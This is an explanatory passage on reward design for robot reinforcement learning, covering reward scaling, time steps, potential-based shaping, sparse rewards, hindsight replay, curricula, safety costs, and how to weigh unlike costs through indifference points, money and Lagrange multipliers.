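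#### Constants without early endings

Adding a constant to every reward can disrupt learning even when it cannot change which policy is best. Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in 15 tasks that never end and trained four algorithms on each task, with ten runs of 3 million steps for each combination of task and algorithm. They subtracted the 100 before comparing the resulting policies with ones trained on the original rewards. Performance dropped in 59 of the 60 combinations. On HalfCheetah, the gain over random behaviour shrank by 96% for TD3, a successor to DDPG, 93% for DDPG, 70% for PPO and 55% for SAC.

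The critic is the likely cause. In a task without end, adding 100 to every reward raises the value of every state by 100/(1 − γ), which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. If the original values differed by a few points, a 1% error in the critic's estimate, now about 100 points, is large enough to hide the differences that the policy needs to learn from. When γ is 0.999, the added value is 100,000. Wan and colleagues also found that raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 generally hurt performance, even without the added constant.

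Reward centring reduces the problem by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. Wan and colleagues report that centring completely removed the harm from the added constant. It also improved results with the original rewards, by an average of 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. The SAC gain comes almost entirely from one task, a simulated swimmer, and averages about 7% without it. Centring suits tasks that continue indefinitely. In a task where a fall ends the episode, subtracting the average reward shifts every reward by a constant, which can change which policy is best.

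### The time step

At 50 control steps a second, the 100 steps of the falling example would last two seconds. If the designer changes the control rate but not the reward function, the total penalty for staying up for two seconds changes, while the penalty for falling does not. The horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards still count, also changes when measured in seconds. For a given γ it is fixed at about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

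| Control steps per second | Cost of staying up for 2 s, undiscounted | Cost of falling at once | Horizon with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 50 | 5 s |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 2 s |
| 100 | 200 | 50 | 1 s |

When the control rate doubles, per-step reward terms add up to twice as much each second, while one-off terms stay the same. The horizon also covers half as many seconds. In this example, a robot running at 20 steps per second should stay up, while one running at 50 should fall.

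The usual remedy for per-step terms is to multiply each weight by the length of the time step, which Isaac Lab and mjlab do automatically. *Visual CPG-RL* (Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert, 2022) includes this factor explicitly in the reward function for a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The weight for forward speed is 3dt, where dt is the time step of 0.01 s, so the term adds at most 0.03 per step, or 3 per second.

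Multiplying reward weights by the length of the time step keeps the per-step terms' totals per second constant, but it changes the size of a one-off term. In Isaac Lab, the humanoids' penalty for a fall has a weight of −200, which gives −4 with a step of 0.02 s. If the designer shortened the step to 0.01 s, the penalty would shrink to −2, and the weight would have to double to −400 to preserve the balance with the per-step terms.

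Asai, Noda and Morimoto (2025), in *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions*, kept rewards in proportion for simulated legs with 3 to 20 control steps a second. Their per-step terms do not include the time step, so they add up faster at higher control rates. To match this, they multiplied the one-off reward for taking a stride by the control rate. Staying upright earns 1 per step, which is 10 per second at ten steps a second and 5 per second at five. A stride earns 0.2 at the higher rate and 0.1 at the lower, so it is worth 0.02 seconds of standing in both cases.

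They also recalculated the discount factor with the formula

γ = 1 − Δt/τ

where Δt is the time step and τ is the horizon in seconds. With their horizon of 2 s, γ is 0.975 at 20 steps a second, 0.95 at ten and 0.9 at five. An alternative is to raise the old γ to the power of the new time step divided by the old one, which preserves the discount over a given time exactly.

A designer may also shorten the horizon on purpose. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.95 for its SAC controller because the robot receives a one-off bonus at the end of its route. The bonus stays the same size, but from 100 steps away it counts for 0.6% of that size instead of 37%, so it has less influence early in the route.

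Multiplying rewards by the time step is less reliable when the steps vary in length. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) tested this on control tasks with irregular steps, using 12 seeds. The multiplication did not improve performance, and in most cases the results were worse or statistically indistinguishable. The paper suggests that it can distort the learning signal and increase its variance. This finding doesn't apply to the usual practice on robots with a constant control rate, where every reward in a run gets the same multiplier.

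### Automatic rescaling

Software can also adjust the scale during training. The crudest method, common in algorithms for Atari video games, keeps only the sign of each reward, so every reward becomes −1, 0 or 1. This keeps the numbers small but changes the task, because a robot would receive the same penalty for using slightly too much torque in one step as for falling.

Running normalisation divides each reward by a running estimate of how much rewards or returns vary. Zhao and colleagues use

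r̂ = r / (σφc + 0.01), with φ = 1/√(1 − γ²)

where σ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards across all the simulated robots. The factor φ converts the spread of single rewards into the spread of discounted returns, on the assumption that successive rewards are independent. It is about 7.1 when γ is 0.99. Since successive rewards are usually related, c corrects the estimate using the returns that the algorithm actually observes. The 0.01 prevents division by zero.

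Zhao and colleagues tested normalisation on a Unitree G1 humanoid learning to follow speed commands, with five seeds. With the original rewards, normalisation improved performance modestly. When they multiplied all rewards by 100, normalisation restored performance to nearly its original level. They recommend it when penalties grow during training or when a designer moves a reward function to another robot. They also suggest watching the critic's error, which should settle well below 1.0. If it stays too high, the designer can scale the rewards down or switch normalisation on.

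Normalisation has drawbacks. The divisor changes during training, so the same movement can earn different rewards at different times. A large bonus for a rare success can raise the measured spread and shrink all the everyday rewards. Because every term is divided by the same number, normalisation cannot correct a torque penalty that is too large compared with the reward for speed.

Normalising rewards can make learning worse. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trained agents with a learned reward for empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent's actions have over its future. In continuous environments, normalising the reward made no significant difference. In Craftax-Classic, a video game, normalising throughout training significantly reduced the empowerment that the agents learned, and a schedule that changed the amount of normalisation during training worked better. The comparison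 is small, with five seeds for the schedule and three for each alternative, and results from a game with a learned reward may not apply to a robot with a hand-written one.

PopArt, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues proposed in 2016, rescales the critic's targets and leaves the rewards alone. Henderson and colleagues describe it as an early attempt at a more principled solution than picking a multiplier by hand. The algorithm keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the target values. The network learns a normalised output n, and the algorithm converts it back to the original units:

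value = σn + μ

Updating μ or σ alone would change every estimate, including those that were already correct. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same time to keep its estimates the same. Suppose μ stays at 0, σ rises from 1 to 100, and the network's output for some state is 50 before the update. The algorithm divides the last layer's parameters by 100, so the output becomes 0.5 and the estimate is still 100 × 0.5 = 50.

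The critic can then learn from targets of a manageable size. Subtracting the mean does not change the incentive to end an episode early, because PopArt adds the mean back. A few extreme targets can still inflate σ and make differences between ordinary targets hard to learn. PopArt returns its estimates in the original reward units, so a SAC policy with a fixed temperature would still explore less if the designer doubled the rewards.

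## What can a designer do when informative reward is rare?

Rescaling rewards cannot help a robot that gets the same reward whatever it does. This often happens when the designer rewards only success. Such a reward is sparse, meaning that it stays at zero or another constant almost everywhere and changes only on success or failure. A dense reward gives informative feedback at nearly every time step.

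### Success-only rewards

A success-only reward specifies only the goal. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), Nair, McGrew and colleagues used such a reward to train a simulated robot arm to move a block. The arm got 0 at each step when the block was within 5 cm of its target and −1 at every other step. A policy can score well only by putting the block in place, and it scores better the sooner it does so. The designer doesn't have to guess how the arm should approach or grip the block.

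The difficulty is reaching the first success. Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million (4¹⁰) episodes. At ten seconds per episode, a single robot would need about four months of continuous attempts for one success. A simulator running 4,096 robots in parallel would need about 43 minutes of simulated time, or about 85 years if the task took twenty choices. Nair and colleagues point out that the search becomes exponentially harder as the task gets longer or the robot has more ways to move.

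A dense reward divides this search into smaller steps. If the designer rewards each correct choice as it happens, a robot choosing at random earns its first reward about once in four attempts, and it can then learn the ten choices one after another. But the designer must know the correct choices, or at least some sign of progress towards them. *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes a trade-off in which the robot learns slowly or not at all if it gets too little reward, but the designer may have fixed its behaviour in advance if reward is too frequent.

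### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known failure of a progress reward comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their algorithm had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

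Riding in circles earned the bicycle a lot of reward. If the goal is far away, a lap with a radius of 20 metres takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then 40 metres back. The bicycle is rewarded for the first half of the lap and not penalised for the second, so it could earn reward for 40 metres of progress on every lap without ending up any closer to the goal.

Klassen (2016) gives a small numerical example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle starts at the first of four places in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between places earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer wants to speed up learning by adding a reward of 3 for each move in the right direction.

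| Reward | Move forward | Move back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus of 3 for moving forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Bonus of 3 forward, penalty of 3 back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the one-sided bonus, the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back, and without discounting or a time limit it can do so forever. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 only once. In the last row, the penalty for moving back cancels the bonus exactly, so a loop earns the same total reward as it did before the designer added shaping.

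### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cancellation into a general rule. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, the discount factor γ is 1 and the potentials of the four places are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

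To see what this does to the return, write Φ₀ for the potential of the first state of an episode, Φ₁ for the second, and so on up to Φ_T for the last. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … + γ^(T−1)(γΦ_T − Φ_(T−1))

The first bracket adds γΦ₁ and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ₂ and the third subtracts it. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, which mathematicians call telescoping, and only two terms remain:

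γ^TΦ_T − Φ₀

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ₀, which depends only on the robot's starting state. The policy doesn't choose that state, so shaping changes the return of every policy from it by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same calculation works from any state along the way, so the best action in each state also stays the same. Klassen points out that because the shift is the same for good and bad policies, a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

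#### Conditions

The proof depends on several conditions that robot software can easily break:

- The shaping has to use the same γ as the learning algorithm.
- The potential has to depend on the state. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, adds that it may also depend on the time. A bonus for a particular action does not fit the formula.
- The potential has to be zero whenever an episode really ends, whether in success or in failure. If a robot falls in a state with a potential of 5 and the software doesn't reset it, the robot keeps a bonus of 5γ^T for having fallen in a promising place.
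- In an endless task, γ has to be below 1 and the potential has to stay within fixed bounds, so that the last term shrinks to nothing.

An artificial time limit is an exception to the third condition. The task continues beyond it, so the potential should stay as it is.

Ng and colleagues also proved a kind of converse, that unless the designer knows more about the task, any other form of added reward may make a worse policy look best. *Reward Shaping* notes that this proof relies on assumptions about how the task's states connect, which a 2022 paper weakened. The notes also trace the basic result to work by Porteus in 1975.

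#### Choosing the potential

The proof holds for any potential, including a useless one. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. With this Φ, the optimal value of every state under the shaped reward is zero, so the robot can find the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these returns would have little need to train the robot, so in practice Φ is a rough estimate of them.

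Klassen's slides show how Ng and colleagues made such an estimate for a robot on a grid. Each step costs 1, and the robot moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. A robot eight cells from the goal needs roughly 8/0.8 = 10 steps, so its potential is −10. When the robot had to collect flags in order, they estimated the remaining cost from the number of flags left.

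Ishihara and colleagues rewarded improvement since the previous step. This reward has nearly the same form as potential-based shaping, and it still failed. Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, but it does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find that policy.

#### Discounting in practice

The γ in the formula can make the added reward misleading over short stretches. If γ is 0.99 and the robot makes progress that raises the potential from 9.00 to 9.05 in one step, the added reward is still negative, at 0.99 × 9.05 − 9.00 ≈ −0.04. When the potential is negative, the robot can receive a positive reward for standing still. At a potential of −10, it receives −9.9 + 10 = +0.1 at every step. These amounts cancel over a whole episode, but an algorithm that learns from short stretches may follow the misleading signal first.

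A designer can avoid this by leaving γ out of the shaping and using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. This reward is zero when the robot stands still and always positive when it makes progress. However, if the algorithm still discounts the return, the potentials no longer cancel completely. In a run that never ends, the remainder amounts to adding (1 − γ)Φ to the reward at every step, or 1% of the potential when γ is 0.99. This can change which policy is best, and its effect depends on the size of the other reward terms.

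### A test on a running humanoid

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grids or simple machines. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tried it on a simulated MIT Humanoid that learned to run at up to about 3.5 m/s, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They controlled ten leg joints and held the arms still. Their baseline reward covered speed and turning commands, smoothness, torque, joint limits, and episodes that ended early, for example in a fall. They then added three shaping terms, for keeping the body upright, holding it 0.6 m above the ground, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical.

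The team compared three versions: the baseline alone, the baseline with the shaping terms added directly at each step, and the baseline with the same terms as potentials. They ran each version ten times with PPO and judged it by the baseline reward, so a large shaping bonus couldn't inflate a score. They found that including γ in the potential formula could make learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 in that formula but kept it at 0.99 in PPO. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee.

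Potential-based shaping made learning only slightly faster and gave a slightly higher final score. Its results varied less from run to run, with a final variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline reward alone. The methods differed more when the team multiplied each shaping weight by factors from 0.1 to 10. With direct shaping, high weights made the robot sacrifice the baseline reward for the shaping terms. The term for keeping the body upright did the most harm, because a runner naturally leans and sways. Performance changed far less with potential-based shaping, so a poorly chosen weight does less damage.

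The height term affected the finished policy differently in the two forms. With direct shaping, the robot ran with its body at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the target the designers had picked by hand. With potential-based shaping, it ran at 0.639 m. The two policies followed speed commands about equally well on average.

Robots trained on the baseline alone tended to run with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. In theory a potential can't make a new gait optimal, so it probably helped the algorithm escape a poor solution, though the remainder from setting γ to 1 may also have contributed. The experiment tested three shaping terms on one simulated robot, so it is good evidence about sensitivity to weights in that setting but doesn't show whether the results transfer to hardware.

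Shortening the time step makes the change in potential over each step smaller but leaves the total over an episode about the same. Software that multiplies every weight by the time step, as Isaac Lab does, would make that total shrink with the time step unless the designer first divides the change in potential by the time step.

A potential also can't enforce a preference, so potential-based shaping suits hints that the robot doesn't have to follow. If a designer wants a humanoid to keep its body at 0.6 m so that it fits under a shelf, the height belongs in the ordinary reward or in a constraint.

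In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) aims for rewards that leave the best policies unchanged, that a person can interpret, and that give the learner useful information. Two of the three methods start from an expert who already knows the best policy and its values, while the third lets the learner build its own reward signals during training. An expert can compute the best policy exactly in the small worlds used in the experiments, such as a room on a 7 × 7 grid, but nobody can do this for a humanoid.

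### Keeping the sparse reward

The designer can also leave the success-only reward alone and change what the robot experiences or learns from.

#### Hindsight experience replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that learns from failed attempts, since an attempt that misses its target still shows how to reach the place where it ended. The policy receives both the state and the goal as inputs. Suppose the robot tries to slide a puck to position A, but the puck stops at B. The algorithm stores the episode once with A as the goal and a reward of −1 at every step. It also stores the episode with B as the goal and recomputes the rewards, so the steps with the puck at B count as successes. The robot learns how to send a puck to B, and after many such misses it can aim at A.

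The team first tested the idea on a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The algorithm flips one bit per step to try to match a random target row, and it gets a reward of −1 until it does. A standard algorithm solved the task for up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with hindsight replay easily solved it for up to 50. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, and the team argues that exploring more widely wouldn't help because no algorithm could search that many.

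Hindsight Experience Replay relabels past attempts as if the outcome the robot reached had been its goal. This method trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up and place a box. The trained policies also worked on a physical robot without further tuning. The method needs a learning algorithm that can reuse old experience, and a task in which any outcome could have been the goal. It also depends on the robot reaching varied outcomes by chance. If an arm never lifts a block, every relabelled goal lies on the table, and the robot learns nothing about lifting.

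#### Curricula

A curriculum starts with easier versions of the task and makes them harder as the robot improves. In the ten-choice example, the designer could start the robot after the ninth choice, where a random guess succeeds one time in four. Once the robot has learned the last choice, the designer starts it after the eighth, and so on back to the beginning, without changing the reward.

Andrychowicz and colleagues used a simple form of this for picking and placing. They recorded one state in which the gripper held the box and started half of the training episodes from it. Nair and colleagues report that this made the task the easiest of the three tasks, while hindsight replay without it failed every time. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they didn't need the recorded state if they put the target sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air, which also mixes easy goals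 with hard ones.

A simulator can place a robot in any state, but on a physical robot a person would have to set up each start. Nair and colleagues add that a suitable starting state is harder to find when the task involves several objects.

#### Demonstrations

A person can also demonstrate the task for the robot. Nair and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations per task in virtual reality. Their algorithm drew on both these demonstrations and the robot's own experience. It trained the policy to imitate the demonstrator only where the critic scored the demonstrator's action above the policy's own, so a clumsy demonstration did not limit the final policy.

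With the same sparse reward, this method learned pushing four times as fast as hindsight replay alone and sliding twice as fast. It also solved picking and placing from ordinary starting positions. Only 7 of the 100 sliding demonstrations reached the target, but the algorithm could still learn from the others by relabelling their goals. The arm also learned to stack several blocks in simulation, in some versions by starting episodes from states in the middle of a demonstration.

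#### Use in 2025 and 2026

The three results above date from 2017 and come from a simulated arm that was given the objects' exact positions. They show that each method can work, but not which is best with current algorithms. Recent robot papers use curricula in particular, though often with a dense reward, as in the staged training of *HORIZON* and the gradually rising penalties of *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*. The subgoal rewards in *Space Robotics Bench* are also dense, although Nair and colleagues solved the same kind of task with a sparse reward.

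Hindsight replay is poorly suited to the usual way of training legged robots, which is with PPO. PPO learns from experience that the current policy has just collected and then discards it, so it has no old episodes to relabel. A robot that follows speed commands also earns a tracking reward at every step, so it rarely has to wait for a success to receive a reward. A handful of papers can't establish how common each method is, but these differences give designers of walking robots little reason to choose hindsight replay.

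### Rare costs

Penalties can also be too rare to learn from. If a robot is penalized only when it collides, the penalty provides no information until the first collision, and it becomes uninformative again as the robot improves. If a policy collides once in 10,000 episodes and each round of training uses 1,000 episodes, about 90% of the rounds contain no collision. In those rounds, the penalty can't distinguish safe behavior from risky behavior that happened to avoid a collision.

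*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) examined a sparse cost in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated navigation tasks with hazard zones and obstacles. The cost is zero except in a hazard zone or a collision. It was kept separate from the reward, and the algorithm had to earn as much reward as possible with an expected total cost no higher than a limit of zero. The paper tested constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which chooses policy updates that should respect the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit. Neither eliminated violations, even after learning had settled.

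The team then designed denser costs by hand, based on the distance to the nearest hazard or obstacle:

| Cost at each step | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only on a violation | Violations continue | Violations continue |
| Distance by which the robot has come closer, never below zero | No violations, reward suffers | Almost no violations, satisfactory reward |
| 1 for any step that brings the robot closer | No violations, very poor reward | Almost no violations, very poor reward |
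| Change in distance, negative when the robot moves away | Violations continue | Violations continue |

The cost function in the second row assigns a cost to every approach, including harmless ones on the way to the robot's goal. With this function, CPO soon stopped violating the limit but earned much less reward, while PPO-Lagrangian reached a reasonable compromise. The same cost function can therefore work well with one algorithm and poorly with another.

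The last row applies potential-based shaping to a cost. This fails because the sum telescopes, so without discounting, the total depends only on how far the robot is from a hazard at the start and at the end. A robot that drives through a hazard and finishes farther away than it began has a negative total, which meets a limit of zero. He et al. also attribute the failure to the negative values. Shaping that is harmless in a reward can make a constraint meaningless, because a constraint depends on the size of the total as well as on the ranking of policies.

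AutoCost replaces the hand design with an automatic search. It starts with 50 small neural networks, each of which defines an additional cost, and trains both algorithms with each one. It keeps the best tenth, alters them at random and repeats the process. Networks are ranked by how few violations they lead to, then by reward once enough of them lead to none. Each generation takes about 100 training runs. The best network added a cost in a margin around each hazard, so the robot was penalized before it entered the hazard itself.

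With this cost, both algorithms reached zero violations in the original task and in others with different goals and obstacles, though they earned less reward than without it. A hand-tuned margin also removed the violations but lost much more reward. On a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, whereas CPO never learned the task with or without the added cost. He et al. caution that the network depends on features of Safety Gym. Zero violations in a finite set of test runs also doesn't prove that a violation is impossible.

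### Should a reward state only outcomes?

Researchers disagree about whether a reward should describe only the result the designer wants or may also guide the robot towards it. Knox and colleagues object to shaping without an assurance of safety, which was common in the driving papers they reviewed. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that hindsight replay worked better with sparse rewards than with shaped ones, and they conclude that a shaped reward is often a compromise on the measure people care about. They add that shaping takes expertise in both learning algorithms and the task, and is impossible when nobody knows what good behaviour looks like. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) also warns that shaping may bias a policy towards less optimal behaviour, and it uses a success-only reward with hindsight replay.

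One argument for guidance is that some robots would learn nothing without it. Kober and colleagues' table tennis robot might wear out before it won a match, and Nair and colleagues' robot arm never learned to lift a block with hindsight replay alone. Guidance can also make up for an incomplete description of the goal. Ha and colleagues' simulated humanoid glided on vibrating joints when it was rewarded only for forward motion. A defender of outcome-only rewards could reply that the vibration is itself a bad outcome, because it damages the machine, and that the designer should have penalized it.

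That reply is right in principle, but it works better for some tasks than others. If a robot has to move a block to a target, checking whether the block is within 5 cm of it covers most of what the designer wants. Whether a walk is acceptable depends on noise, wear, stability and appearance, and a designer may recognise a bad gait long before being able to list everything wrong with it. In practice, a penalty on joint acceleration is a proxy for several of these at once, so removing it on principle would make the reward a less accurate measure of what the designer wants.

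The two sides also disagree less than they seem to about temporary guidance. Demonstrations and easier starting positions both rely on the designer's ideas about how to do a task, but the success-only reward still determines which policy is best. An exact potential adds guidance to the reward function itself without changing which policy is best. The objection applies mainly to guidance that still earns reward after the robot has learned the task, like the height term that held the MIT Humanoid at 0.596 m. For manipulation with a clear test of success, the experiments favour a sparse reward with demonstrations or a curriculum. For locomotion, a dense reward is still the practical choice, but its designer can at least record which terms measure outcomes and check how the trained robot performs on those terms alone.

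## How can unlike costs be weighed against one another?

Weights set an exchange rate between quantities with different units. Suppose a robot arm's cost function adds 1 for each centimetre of error in placing a part and 0.02 for each joule of energy used. An error of 1 cm then adds the same cost as 50 J, so the best policy uses up to 50 J more to place the part a centimetre more accurately. If the designer doubles the energy weight, the limit drops to 25 J. The two weights fix this rate even if the designer never considered it.

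The exchange rate between error and energy stays constant only when both terms are linear. If the cost function penalises the square of the error, going from 5 cm to 4 cm lowers the squared error by 9 cm², while going from 1 cm to 0 lowers it by 1 cm². The arm would then use up to 450 J to remove the first centimetre of error but only 50 J to remove the last.

Knox and colleagues suspect that designers set weights by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to compare quantities measured in different units. Even a single item, such as breaking the law, can involve several units. The driver may pay a fine, lose time with the police and the courts, or go to prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting days in prison into dollars.

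### Indifference points

A designer can check an exchange rate by working out which gambles the reward function favours. Utility theory, the study of consistent preferences, supplies the method. If someone ranks three outcomes, there should be some probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Knox and colleagues use this indifference point to test driving rewards. With G for the return of a trip and p for the probability of arriving safely, the point is where

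G(parked) = p·G(arrival) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Suppose arriving earns 100, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. Then

0 = 100p − 50(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/3. A policy that crashes on two trips in three is worth as much as not driving at all. One that crashes on 60% of trips has an expected return of 40 − 30 = 10, so training would prefer it to staying parked.

The designer can also start from a tolerable crash rate q and solve for the penalty:

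penalty = 100 × (1 − q)/q

| Crash rate at which driving equals parking | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 50 |
| 1 in 10 | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,999,900 |

A designer who would accept one crash in 100,000 trips therefore needs a penalty of about 10 million. Few people would guess that number, and a penalty that large can disrupt the critic's training.

Crash rates per trip are hard to compare with accident statistics, so Knox and colleagues convert them to distance. They assume that each crash happens halfway, which makes the distance per crash

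(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

On a 10 km route, the penalty of 50 corresponds to one crash every 10 km, and the penalty of 10 million to one every million km.

The tolerated crash rate also depends on the reward for doing nothing, even if that reward has nothing to do with safety. If the designer deducts 10 for leaving the passenger stranded, the first calculation becomes −10 = 100p − 50(1 − p), and the tolerated crash rate rises from 67% to 73%. The most risk-averse of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined was for a system called LeTS-Drive. The car loses 1 point for every second before it reaches its goal, so it loses 120 points by parking for two minutes. The collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. It therefore rises with the severity of the collision, from 1,500 at walking pace (1 m/s) to 25,500 at 5 m/s.

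The same test works for other robots if the designer can name a safe default and the good and bad outcomes of a riskier action. For an arm that carries glassware, these might be leaving the glass on the table, delivering it and dropping it. If delivering the glass earns 1, leaving it earns 0 and dropping it carries a penalty of 4, then trying to deliver it has the same expected reward as leaving it when the arm drops one glass in five. Most people can judge whether one broken glass in five is acceptable more easily than whether 4 is a sensible penalty.

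### Money as a common unit

If all the terms have the same unit, the designer can add them without weights. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the unit for driving, with a reward equal to the expected change in net profit for everyone affected. Researchers already use currency in tasks such as stock trading and tax collection, where profit or revenue is the goal, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a driving policy this way.

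Some outcomes without a market price can still be valued in money. Government agencies use a value of statistical life, which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $116 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death, which was the US Department of Transportation's figure in 2020. At that value, a taxi trip with a net benefit of $20 breaks even at one death in 580,000 trips, if the reward counts no other harm.

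Pricing a term in money can also show that it stands for something other than what its name suggests. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, 1,000 J of electricity costs about $0.00006. If a centimetre of placement error causes one cent of rework, it costs as much as about 180,000 J, compared with 50 J in the opening example. A designer who still wants to use 50 J must care about something besides the electricity bill, such as battery life, heat or gear wear, and could price that directly.

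Expressing costs in money does not determine whose costs count. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives, and the right balance may differ from one region to another. A designer also cannot use the price of a small statistical risk to decide what a car should do when it is about to hit a particular person. Pricing works best for outcomes such as scrap, delay and repairs, for which a company already has invoices.

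### Events to avoid at any cost

Some designers would say that no number of successful trips makes up for a death. In the formula above, that means an infinite penalty, which gives every policy with any chance of a fatal crash an expected return of minus infinity. A car that kills someone every day and one that does so once in a billion trips then get the same score, so training does not favor the safer one.

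The designer could instead compare policies by their risk of death first and look at other outcomes only to break ties. This ranks the two cars correctly, but even the smallest reduction in risk outweighs any amount of useful driving, so the best policy will probably be to stay parked.

People who call an event unacceptable usually still tolerate some chance of it. Knox and colleagues note that American law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, and they take this as a very rough guide to the risk society accepts. A designer can state such a tolerance directly, as a limit on how often the event may happen, instead of giving the event a reward value to be traded against others.

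### What weighted sums cannot reach

Prices and indifference points help a designer choose weights, but some behaviours cannot score highest under any weights. Suppose a delivery robot can learn three behaviours, which score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for speed and gentle handling. The first is fast but breaks the parcel, the second is acceptable on both counts, and the third is gentle but far too late. Neither extreme beats the second behaviour on both counts, but one of them always has a higher weighted total.

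| Weight on speed | Weight on gentleness | Fast (10, 0) | Balanced (4, 4) | Gentle (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Suppose two extreme behaviours score (10, 0) and (0, 10) on two objectives, and a balanced behaviour scores (4, 4). When the weights add up to 1, the balanced behaviour's weighted sum is always 4, and the better extreme's is at least 5. Since only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, no positive weights select the balanced behaviour. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the two extremes, and a point below such a line never has the highest weighted sum. If the balanced behaviour had scored (6, 6), equal weights would have selected it. A designer rarely knows before training whether the balanced behaviour will lie above or below the line.

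This is a fault only if the designer cares about individual deliveries. A robot that chooses between the two extremes by coin toss before each trip averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both measures, but every parcel arrives either broken or too late.

The balanced behaviour ranks highest if each delivery is scored by the lower of its two numbers, which gives 0, 4 and 0. However, standard algorithms maximise a sum of rewards for individual steps, and the minimum of two episode totals is not such a sum. Knox and colleagues give a similar example for driving, where success might mean both reaching the destination and not colliding. They warn that a linear sum may be the wrong form for such a goal.

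Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the terms separate and learns a set of policies, so the designer can pick among them or set the weights after training. Knox and colleagues think this could suit driving because a car could adjust the weight on fuel as prices change, without learning to drive again. If the algorithm finds policies only by maximising weighted sums, the balanced behaviour will still be missing from the set.

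### Constraints and multipliers

A constraint replaces an exchange rate with a limit. The designer asks for as much reward as possible while some cost stays at or below a stated level. The usual way to train such a policy is to subtract the cost from the reward with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier:

1. The algorithm starts with a low multiplier, often zero.
2. It trains the policy for a while on the reward minus the multiplier times the cost.
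3. It measures the cost and compares it with the limit.
4. If the cost is too high, it raises the multiplier in proportion to the excess. If the cost is below the limit, it lowers the multiplier, but never below zero.
5. It returns to step 2 and continues until the cost settles at the limit or the multiplier reaches zero.

Suppose a walking robot's reward is its speed v in metres per second, walking at that speed takes v² kilowatts, and the power limit is 1 kW. For a given multiplier λ, the algorithm maximises v − λ(v² − 1), so the best speed is 1/(2λ). In the table, λ starts at 0.25, and each round adds a tenth of the excess power, v² − 1, to it.

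| Round | Multiplier | Best speed | Power | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 m/s | 4.00 kW | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.91 m/s | 0.83 kW | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.94 m/s | 0.88 kW | −0.01 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 kW | 0 |

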